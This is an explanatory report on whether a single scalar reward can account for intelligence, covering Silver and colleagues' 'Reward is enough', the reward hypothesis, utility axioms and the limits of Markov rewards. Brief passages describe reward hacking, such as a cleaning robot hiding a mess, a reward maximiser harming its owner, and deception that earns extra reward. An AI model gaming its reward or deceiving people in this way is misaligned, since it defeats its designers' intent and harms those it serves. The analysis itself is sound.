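# Is a single scalar reward enough for intelligence? The objections to reward-only accounts of AI

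## What the reward-only account claims

In reinforcement learning, one of the main kinds of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The method has produced programs that master board games and video games, and robots that learn to grip objects. Four of its leading figures, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the AI company DeepMind, made a much larger claim for it in *Reward is enough* (2021, *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 299). They proposed that the pursuit of a single numerical reward could account for intelligence as a whole, including perception, language and social skill.

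Researchers had usually given each of these abilities its own objective. A vision system minimised its errors in recognising objects, for example, while a language system learned to parse sentences. Silver and his co-authors thought that one objective could replace them all. Their critics dispute different claims in the article, and these claims need different evidence. Some deny that one number can express every goal. Others accept that it can, but deny that reward explains language or doubt that any real system could learn all these abilities from a single reward.

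### The reinforcement learning loop

The theory divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. The environment responds with a new observation, and the loop repeats. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the agent has at time t a history

Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

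and its action is a function of that history, Aₜ = α(Hₜ). The next observation depends on the history, the latest action and possibly chance. The rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed is its policy.

In this account, the agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a squirrel's legs and teeth belong to the environment, as do all the other squirrels. The agent also has limited memory and limited time to think. For example, a lion keeps approaching while the agent works out whether to run.

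At every step, the agent's observations include the reward Rₜ, a single number (a "scalar") that measures progress towards the goal. It can come from a game's scoring rule, a sensor, or a person pressing a thumbs-up button. Reward differs from pleasure, at least in principle. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who puts up with pain in training to achieve something later.

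The agent's task is to maximise the total reward over time, which researchers call the return. A common version counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return across possible outcomes.

Suppose a squirrel can eat a nut now for a reward of 1, or bury a small store and dig it up two steps later, for rewards of 0, 0 and 3. With γ = 0.9, eating now gives a return of 1 and burying gives 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so the squirrel should bury the store. With γ = 0.5, burying gives only 0.75, so it should eat. If γ is 0.9 but a neighbour robs half of all stores, the expected return from burying drops to about 1.22, which is still better than eating. If the neighbour robs 60 per cent of them, it drops to 0.97, and the squirrel should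 eat. A squirrel that could mislead its neighbour about where the nuts are would therefore earn more reward, even though the reward counts only food.

### Three claims

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. It is a claim about what rewards can express, not about how an agent learns or how clever it is. In an interview in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that the several goals most people would say they have, such as a good job, a nice house and time with their family, are all parts of getting one reward, and that we have to trade them off because we cannot have everything. He called the single number his "null hypothesis", to keep for as long as he could, and did not present the idea as proven. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling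 the Reward Hypothesis*, later worked out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021, is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent acting in its environment. In a footnote, they distinguish it from the older reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals, while theirs is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

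Either hypothesis could be false while the other is true. If a mathematician found a goal that no reward can express, the reward hypothesis would fail, but a squirrel might still need memory and planning to minimise its hunger. Conversely, even if a reward could express every goal, human language might have arisen for reasons that have little to do with maximising reward.

An engineer can get almost any behaviour from a program by rewarding it directly. If programs get a point for every object they name correctly, the one with the most points will be good at naming objects. The 2021 hypothesis would be trivial if it meant only this. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and say that they intend something "much stronger". On their view, abilities appear as a by-product of pursuing some ordinary goal like food, without being rewarded directly.

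The learning conjecture, as this report calls it, is the claim that agents which learn by trial and error to maximise reward would, in a rich enough environment, acquire these abilities in practice. It is the boldest of the three claims, and the prospect of building a general AI in this way depends on it. Sutton was careful about it in the AIhub interview: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." The article's abstract goes further, suggesting that powerful reinforcement learning agents could themselves be a solution to artificial general intelligence. Silver and Sutton, two of the article's four authors, restated the claim with more confidence in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they predicted a new generation of agents that would reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience".

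Much of the confusion between the claims comes from how intelligence is defined. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling and colleagues point out that if one accepts both this definition and the reward hypothesis, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) treats the same two ideas as the foundation of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) lists that hypothesis among definitions of intelligence. Sutton told AIhub that an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

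That argument shows that a sufficiently general reward maximiser would count as intelligent. Silver and his co-authors need a further argument, about environments, to reach the more interesting conclusion that an agent pursuing food would develop language.

### From demanding environments to abilities

"Reward is Enough" uses a squirrel as its main illustration. It treats the squirrel's brain as a decision-making system that receives sensations and sends commands to the body, with satiation, or negative hunger, as the reward. To keep hunger low, the squirrel must presumably identify good nuts (perception), understand them (knowledge), collect them (motor control), choose where to store them (planning), find them again (memory), and bluff about their locations so that others don't steal them (social intelligence). The squirrel needs these abilities because its world has wind and snow, loose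 soil, nuts of different shapes, and thieves, even though the reward itself specifies only satiation.

Put in general terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's objective is to maximise its reward.
2. The environment is so complex that behaviour without a certain ability earns less reward than behaviour with it.
3. Therefore any behaviour that maximises reward in that environment exhibits the ability.

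Silver and colleagues apply this reasoning to seven abilities or groups of abilities. For most of them, they contrast an existing formulation with what a richer world would require.

| Ability | Existing formulation | Why a rich environment would demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and learning | None given | A newborn gazelle must know at once to run from a lion; a human child may grow up in the Arctic or in Africa and must learn which dangers matter |
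| Perception | Fewest errors on labelled examples | Mistaking a crocodile for a log costs more when swimming than when walking, and looking around takes energy |
| Social intelligence | Equilibrium of a game | An agent that can anticipate and influence others usually earns more, and can exploit their mistakes |
| Language | Predicting text in a large corpus | Speakers warn, negotiate and persuade, often about events that no corpus covers |
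| Generalisation | Transfer from one task or data set to another | A fruit-eating animal meets new trees, injuries and droughts within a single life |
| Imitation | Copying a teacher's recorded actions | A baby watches its mother and may copy her choice of food without copying her muscle movements |
| General intelligence | Performance across a set of environments | One complex life already contains many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing |

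"Reward is enough" claims three advantages for explaining abilities as ways to maximise reward. First, this explains why an ability exists. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, a reason that a theory of image classification leaves out. Second, it covers aspects of an ability that are otherwise hard to formalise, such as the social skill of calming an angry, irrational aggressor. Third, it explains how abilities fit together, since they all serve one goal from the start and nobody has to connect separate modules afterwards.

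On this account, the choice of reward matters less than one might expect. A squirrel that maximised survival time or minimised pain would need much the same perception and movement as one that minimised hunger. Silver and his co-authors infer that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward signal, and they think even collecting pebbles for reward could require a wide range of skills.

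Silver and his co-authors argue from the reward-is-enough hypothesis to the learning conjecture by appealing to an agent's limited capacity. The things an agent might need to know in a rich world far outnumber what it can store, so a designer cannot install all of it in advance. The agent has to learn what its own life happens to require, and they consider interaction the most general way to do that.

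"Reward Is Enough" also gives reasons for preferring reward to its rivals. A system that only predicts its observations has no principle for choosing actions. A system that learns from human examples may not go beyond what humans already do, just as a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The paper treats evolution as a case of its own theory, with reproductive success as the reward.

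The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the premise about what the environment demands. For example, when γ = 0.9 and there are no thieves, a squirrel that cannot remember where it buried its store does best by eating at once, for a return of 1. This is less than the 2.43 available to a squirrel that can find its store, so a squirrel with the highest possible return must have some way of finding it again. But the forgetful squirrel still eats, and a creature can do tolerably well without many of the abilities on the list. The conclusion therefore applies to behaviour at or near the maximum return and is weaker for behaviour that earns less.

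The agent's limits also matter. Memory takes up brain tissue and planning takes time, so the best available policy for an agent with a small brain may leave an ability out. Whether an environment demands language depends on how much reward language brings compared with the brain tissue and time it uses. This is an empirical question for each ability and each environment. The answer for the squirrel is qualified with "presumably" and not measured, which is reasonable in a position paper. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat complained that the hypothesis was so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeated it without offering specific evidence. The second complaint is a little unfair, because the position paper does cite successes in games and robotics, though it describes those settings as far narrower than the environments that animals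 face.

### What the article does not claim

Silver and his co-authors offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, the ability to learn from a practical amount of experience. They accept that the speed and extent of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (anything in the agent, apart from the data, that makes it prefer some solutions to others). They also accept that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

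"Reward is enough" also does not commit to an algorithm. It says that a good agent might use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and that it may learn to predict its observations or build a model of the world if that helps it earn more reward. Reward alone defines the agent's objective, but the paper leaves open how the agent works inside. When an AIhub interviewer suggested that the article should have discussed internal models, Sutton agreed that they matter: "You need a model in order to get a reward." The paper also does not claim that an agent must start from nothing. The gazelle's fear of lions is innate, and it says that a designer may have to supply such knowledge to an artificial agent.

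The argument does not imply that the reward is safe to maximise or that it matches what people want. An agent could fit the hypothesis perfectly and still do its owner serious harm. Popular accounts sometimes blur this. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* presents the 2021 claim as one about reinforcement learning with "a well-designed reward signal". The 2021 paper makes nearly the opposite point, that intelligence may emerge even from a reward that nobody designed with much care. Silver and Sutton addressed safety in 2025. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they suggested that agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences and that user feedback could refine the reward. Their proposal is about how to use such agents and adds no support for the hypothesis.

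### Which objection strikes which claim

Objections about what a single number can express apply to the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Pointing out that animals have several drives is not enough to refute the hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that a fixed function can collapse many drives into one number, and locates the difficulty in the form that some drives take. Even if these objections succeeded completely, they would leave open how much intelligence the goals that a reward can express are able to produce.

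Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise a broader objection, based on multiple objectives, in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that agents maximise reward but deny that the reward can always be a single number. They would replace it with a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. Of the abilities that the reward-is-enough hypothesis claims to explain, they concede that a scalar is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language. They dispute that it accounts for the full complexity of human language, for social intelligence, or for generalising to new tasks.

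In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the same hypothesis more thoroughly. He argues that reward maximisation fails to explain any of the main abilities on the list, and that the idea overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without appealing to what happens inside the mind. Silver et al. had anticipated this comparison and replied that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, may build and use internal states.

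Reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention, is compatible with all three claims. A cleaning robot that hides the mess may be showing considerable intelligence. Reward hacking is instead a problem for the plan to build useful machines by writing down a reward and maximising it. Separately from their argument about abilities, Vamplew and colleagues think that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it the wrong way to do so. One reward may also teach different agents different goals. This too is mostly a problem for that plan, since an agent may acquire every ability on the list and use it for a goal the designer didn't intend.

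The learning conjecture faces different doubts. The reward may carry too little information, or successful agents may owe their abstractions and planning to knowledge from other sources. Experiments can test these doubts directly, but they are much less able to test the reward-is-enough hypothesis. If an agent trained on reward fails to develop some ability, a defender can always answer that it had not really maximised its reward or that its environment was not rich enough. This is one reason critics call the hypothesis circular.

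## Which goals a single reward can express

The reward hypothesis is about goals in general, so a test of it needs a definition of a goal that doesn't already mention reward. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ranking of the histories an agent may go through. Chance plays a part in most environments, so the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 30 per cent chance of one history and a 70 per cent chance of another. The environment limits which histories can occur but is not part of the goal. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some time onwards, the mixture of histories it produces always ranks higher.

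The hypothesis then comes down to the mathematical question of which rankings of policies match the order of their expected returns under some reward. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, supplied most of the answer in the 1940s. They set out four conditions, or axioms, under which someone's preferences amount to maximising the average of some number.

### The four axioms

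Completeness means that for any two gambles A and B, the goal ranks A above B, B above A, or the two as equal. Liking an apple and a banana equally is consistent with the axiom. The axiom rules out having no view on how two options compare, as we may when comparing justice with mercy.

Transitivity means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. This rules out cycles in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. No set of numbers could represent such a cycle, because A's number would have to be larger than itself.

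Under independence, if A ranks above B, then a coin toss that gives A on heads and some third outcome C on tails must rank above one that gives B on heads and C on tails. Both tosses give C on tails, so only the outcome on heads should affect the ranking. The same must hold for biased coins.

Goals that limit an average break this axiom. Suppose a courier robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while keeping its risk of a collision at or below 1 per cent. A slow route delivers 5 parcels with no risk and a fast route delivers 10 with a 2 per cent risk, so the slow route ranks higher. Now suppose someone first tosses a coin and leaves the robot in its depot if it lands tails. The slow route would then deliver 2.5 parcels on average. The fast route would deliver 5, and its overall risk would be 1 per cent because the robot drives only half the time. That is within the limit, so the fast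 route now ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on the expected totals of others.

The continuity axiom requires that if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which B is as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A person who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money violates this axiom, because no such probability exists. Lexicographic goals, which give one objective absolute priority over another, violate it in the same way.

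Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that gives higher-ranked gambles higher utility, with each gamble's utility equal to the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The ranking determines u except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

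A designer can turn any such utility into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at each step. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history followed by one more step t, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

For example, the owner of a house plant may want a robot to water it exactly once a day. Suppose a day with exactly one watering has a utility of 1, any other day has a utility of 0, and the robot's reward for each watering is the change in utility. The first watering raises the utility from 0 to 1, so its reward is 1. A second lowers the utility to 0, so its reward is −1, and a third leaves it unchanged, so its reward is 0. When the rewards are added up, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total equals the utility of the whole day.

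The four axioms are therefore already enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial. It is hard to use in practice, because a history-based reward may require a complete memory of the past, which no real agent or designer has. Such a reward is also hard to learn because there are so many possible histories. With ten possible observations and ten actions, there are 100 kinds of step and ten billion possible histories of five steps.

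### The fifth axiom

Most reinforcement learning therefore uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, so the robot's second watering would have to earn the same reward as its first. Bowling and colleagues found an extra condition on goals that makes a Markov reward possible, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

The condition has to be about how much better one history is than another, while a ranking only gives their order. Gambles solve this problem. A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when a coin toss between A and D is as good as a coin toss between B and C, because both statements mean that u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Using biased coins in the same way, one can say that one difference is some multiple of another. The fifth axiom says that for each step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all futures A and B, the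 following two gambles are equally good:

- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the step t in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it. Suppose γ(t) = 1, two histories are equally likely, and t must be placed in front of one of them. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent to which history t delays, even if one is far better than the other, because the chance of going through t is the same either way.

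The Markov reward theorem says that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function, with the empty history at zero, of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The formula follows from the fifth axiom when B is the empty history. Then u(B) = 0 and t·B is the step t, so the axiom becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), where u(t) is the reward r(t). Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every future A. The expression therefore has the same value for any two futures A and B, and setting those values equal and rearranging gives the axiom.

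Applying the formula at each step gives the discounted return of reinforcement learning, except that the discount rate may vary between steps. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual version, and a constant γ of 1 gives a plain sum. A step with γ = 0 ends an episode, such as a game. The ranking determines which case applies. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that recovers r and γ from comparisons between gambles.

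The plant breaks the fifth axiom. Before any watering, watering once is better by 1 than waiting. After one watering, waiting is better by 1 than watering again. The first watering therefore changes the difference from 1 to −1, which would require γ = −1. In general, the axiom rules out any goal for which the better of two continuations depends on what came before.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had stated this idea more directly in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Under their memorylessness axiom, A ranks at least as high as B exactly when t followed by A ranks at least as high as t followed by B. This is equivalent to the fifth axiom if the discount may exceed 1. They also studied stricter conditions. Under additivity, rewards add up without discounting. If preferences are path-oblivious, meaning they depend only on where the agent starts and ends, utility is the change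 in some quantity attached to states, much as the net height gained on a walk depends only on its two ends.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can capture

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Precup and Singh, who also co-wrote "Reward is enough", examines which tasks a reward can express. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice can state the task in one of three ways. She can list the policies she finds acceptable. She can rank policies, calling some great and others bad and giving no opinion on the rest. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, for example by asking Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. A small example proves that, for all three, there are tasks that no Markov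 reward captures.

A hypothetical robot alternates between a left room and a right room, regardless of its actions. In each room it switches on either a red light (action a) or a blue one (action b). Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't mind which room gets which. If we write a policy as a pair, with the action for the left room first, the acceptable policies are (a,b) and (b,a), and the unacceptable ones are (a,a) and (b,b).

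Let L(x) be the reward for action x in the left room and R(y) the reward for action y in the right room. Starting on the left, a robot with policy (x,y) has the return

V(x,y) = L(x) + γR(y) + γ²L(x) + γ³R(y) + … = [L(x) + γR(y)] / (1 − γ²)

This has one part for the left room and one for the right, and neither part depends on what happens in the other room. It follows that

V(a,b) + V(b,a) = V(a,a) + V(b,b)

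because each side contains L(a), L(b), R(a) and R(b) exactly once, with the same weights. Suppose that both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of M each. The left side is then 2M. Neither unacceptable policy can have a return above M, so both must have a return of exactly M, and the robot does equally well with matching lights. A weaker demand fails too. No reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, since the two pairs always have the same average return.

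Abel and colleagues show that the acceptable policies cannot be the only optimal ones, whatever the discount rate or the rule for moving between the two states. The same limit applies to the other two ways of stating a task, since Alice could instead rank the four policies or the four possible two-step trajectories.

The robot only needs to remember its previous action. If the state consists of the room and the last colour used, the reward can be 1 whenever the new colour differs from the last one and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. Both acceptable policies then have a return of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 when γ = 0.9, and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0. The reward is still a single number, and it is Markov with respect to the larger state. Likewise, a Markov reward could express the watering goal if a sensor showed whether the plant had already been watered today. Whether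 a goal needs a history-based reward depends on how much of the past the current state records.

The owner of the lights could also choose one arrangement, such as red on the left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal, such as one that gives 1 for the assigned action and 0 for any other. But they think a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward then has to distinguish between imperfect ones. The choice of standard matters because a Markov reward can express every task if a task is just one such policy, whereas most of the impossibility results concern orderings or sets of policies.

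One kind of failure that Abel and colleagues found is less serious. Suppose the robot never enters the right room, but its owner accepts only policies that would use a red light there. No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a room the robot never visits. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start because the two policies lead to identical histories, and this exclusion seems harmless.

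### Finding the reward when there is one

If a suitable Markov reward exists, Abel and colleagues can find it as long as they know the environment. For a given policy, they calculate how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. They then use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, to look for the rewards that satisfy all of them by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, as it is with the two rooms, no reward captures the task.

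The number of policies could make this very slow, since an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion of them. When Alice gives a set of acceptable policies, however, the algorithm only needs to compare them with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy can be improved into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, and a path that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through the fringe to enter it. So if the acceptable policies earn more reward than those in the fringe, they also earn more than every other unacceptable policy. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided rewards can take any value. A version of the problem that restricts rewards to a finite list of values is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no efficient way to solve it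 in general.

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two worlds in which the same two actions have opposite effects. In the first world, action a keeps the agent in its current state and action b moves it to the other state, while in the second world the effects are swapped. The task is to take a in the first state and b in the second. This means staying in the first state in the first world and in the second state in the second world, so no reward based only on the state works in both. Their proof covers only rewards of this kind. In this example, a reward that also depends on the action would work in both worlds if it favored a in the first state and b in the second.

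To see how common inexpressible tasks are, the group generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share of expressible sets was higher when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest, without tying for first place. It was lower when the sets were larger or the policies in them less alike. These results show that the two-room task is not an isolated case, but we can't infer much from them about how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, because people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random.

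In a second experiment, a standard learning algorithm (Q-learning) had to cross a small grid with a goal in one square and fire in another. On each move, it had a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Abel and colleagues accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, these policies aim away from it and rely on slipping to make progress. With the reward that linear programming produced, the algorithm quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The result confirms that the method works, but the designed reward had an advantage because it was computed from the two accepted policies.

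### Goals that weigh the future differently

A Markov reward with a fixed discount factor can fail to express a goal even when the relevant past is fully visible. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down but never climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and Pitis also gives values to several plans that involve jumping down. These values don't look irrational. But with one state for each path and any fixed discount factor γ below 1, the rewards that fit the values of the other plans make staying on the high path worth less than staying on the middle one.

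Pitis's solution is to let the discount rate depend on the state and action. It may even exceed 1 for a while, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run. He derives this form from seven axioms: conditions equivalent to the four above, indifference between policies that lead to identical behaviour, a mild form of impatience, and dynamic consistency, which means that an agent's preferences among plans for tomorrow stay the same when tomorrow comes. He also shows that an ordinary reward with a fixed discount rate can always match the true value of the best policy, although it may give the wrong values for worse ones. Later work on flexible discounting includes *AdaGamma* (2026), on state-dependent discount rates, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), on general discounting for risk-sensitive agents.

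Matters get harder when one agent serves two goals with different discount rates. The example in Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, will be familiar to many readers. Each day a person either plays, for a reward of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3. Future play loses half its value with each day of delay, but future work loses only a tenth. Adding up the two values gives:

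| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the person faces the same table, so the best plan is again to play for one more day. A person who always follows the best plan therefore never works, which is the worst of the four plans.

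Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each goal satisfies the four axioms and dynamic consistency, and the combined goal is indifferent whenever all the separate goals are. If the method of combination has to work for any goals, whatever their discount rates, and give each of them some influence, then the combined goal will sometimes violate at least one of the axioms or dynamic consistency. The problem disappears if all the discount rates are equal.

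Memory helps here too. The person only has to remember how far each goal has already been discounted, instead of starting afresh every morning. On the first day, play adds 0.5 and work adds 0.3, so play is the better choice. Seen from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so work is better from then on. Pitis proposes a scheme that needs one extra parameter for each goal. The reward is still one number, but it depends on more than today's choice. He concludes that the result "pushes Sutton's reward hypothesis to its limits", which seems right for Markov rewards but too strong for rewards in general.

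### Risk

Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the return grows. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot do this. If γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one's return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm or square root of another's.

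Suppose a squirrel finds either one nut or none on each of two days, and values its total at the square root of the number of nuts, so that two nuts are worth about 1.41. A nut on the second day is worth 1 if the squirrel found none on the first, but only 0.41 if it found one. If the state doesn't include the first day's result, a Markov reward must be the same in both cases. Adding the number of nuts found so far to the state allows the reward to differ. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent never returns to an earlier state until it reaches the end. They object that writing such a reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment and that it might fail in a different one. A running total avoids most of this objection because an agent can keep one in any environment.

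Penalising variance, another common way to discourage risk, breaks independence, and memory cannot repair that. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. With a strong enough penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state solves it. This is true of the best policy in their example, but the larger state does not restore independence. Suppose the goal is the average minus four times the variance. A certain 2 then ranks above a certain 1. Now replace each with a coin flip that gives the same amount on heads and 0 on tails. The gamble on 2 scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the gamble on 1 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the order reverses. Independence seems a reasonable requirement here, because the goal that violates it prefers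 a gamble that gives less on heads and no more on tails.

### What an agent could have done

A person may tell a cleaning robot that it should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such instructions modal tasks, because they concern what is possible and not only what happens. They prove that for any modal task and any one known environment, some ordinary reward expresses the task. But no single ordinary reward expresses it in all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

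Suppose two buildings have the same layout, but a certain door locks behind the robot in only one of them. Going through the door should reduce the reward only in that building, although the state and the action are the same in both. Memory doesn't solve this, because a robot that goes through the door and never tries to come back may have the same history in both buildings, even though it disobeyed the instruction in only one.

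This is a problem for any account that defines goals as rankings of histories. Pitis has a similar reservation. When a driver jumps a red light and nothing happens, people judge the trajectory partly by what might have happened. He therefore doubts that rankings of trajectories have to satisfy the axioms, and he ranks prospects instead. A prospect is a starting state and a policy for the future, so its outcome still depends on chance.

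The robot may still need only one number. In a version of their theory for designers, Bowling and colleagues allow the person who sets the reward to observe things that the agent cannot. A designer with a plan of the building could calculate a single reward that covers the locked door. Skalse and Abate reply that listing every safe state by hand is laborious and that the point of reinforcement learning is to work in unknown environments. This is a good argument against hand-written rewards, but it would be much weaker if the agent could learn the rules of its environment and the reward could use that knowledge.

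### Must a rational goal obey the axioms?

Most of these failures are due to the Markov restriction and not to the use of a single number.

| Goal | What it breaks | Can one number with memory express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different lights in the two rooms | Fifth axiom | Yes, by remembering the last colour |
| Square root of the total number of nuts | Fifth axiom | Yes, by keeping a running total |
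| Work and play with different discount rates | Fifth axiom | Yes, by tracking how far each has been discounted |
| Always being able to return | The definition of a goal as a ranking of histories | Only if the reward can also use the rules of the environment |
| A limit on the average risk of collision | Independence | No |
| A penalty on variance | Independence | No, though it may still pick out the best policy |
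| Absolute priority for one objective | Continuity | No |

Wanting two rooms to have different colours is not irrational, and a designer whose goal violates the fifth axiom can add information to the state. The last three goals in the table count against scalar reward itself, so a defender of the reward hypothesis has to say that something is wrong with them.

The defence of independence relies on what happens as an agent learns more. Before the coin toss, the courier robot plans to take the fast route if the coin lands heads. When it does land heads, the risk of the fast route rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, so the robot switches to the slow one, even though it had good reason to expect heads half the time and had already planned for it. Bowling and colleagues single out a weaker requirement that follows from independence. It says that the best way to continue after some history should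 not change when that history becomes certain. They find this much harder to reject than independence, and constrained goals violate it.

The argument is strong for a single robot on a single trip, but weaker for the owner of a thousand robots who wants to keep the fleet's accident rate below 1 per cent. The owner can reasonably send half the fleet out on the fast route and keep the other half in the depot, and has no reason to change the plan afterwards. But the owner's goal concerns the fleet's record, so one can try to express it with a reward for the fleet as a whole that depends on how many collisions there have been.

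Fairness is a harder case for independence. A parent with one sweet and two children may not care which child gets it, yet prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either. Independence implies that the coin toss can be no better than its two equally good outcomes. The usual reply is that the outcomes differ, because a child who lost a fair toss had a chance, unlike a child whom the parent passed over. If the history records how the parent decided, the preference no longer breaks the axiom. But if we can always redescribe outcomes to rescue an axiom, we can make almost any behaviour fit, and we then learn very little about goals from the claim that they all reduce to reward.

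Completeness is doubtful because people often have no settled view about how much of one good thing to give up for another. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to do utility theory without the axiom. An agent still has to act, however, and a reward will rank its options regardless. Abel and colleagues allow for gaps in Alice's orderings, but their algorithm fills them with whatever rankings are convenient. The resulting reward respects all of Alice's preferences and adds many she doesn't have.

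Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found many ways in which people's choices violate the axioms. For instance, a person may prefer 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, then take the 100 dollars when the hundredth day arrives. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that people can pursue sensible goals badly. This is fair, but their theorem covers only goals that someone can state rationally, and whether all human goals are of that kind is disputed. If some of the inconsistency lies in what people want, and not just in how they pursue it, a reward can represent those wants only after someone has decided how to resolve the inconsistency.

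## Several objectives in one number

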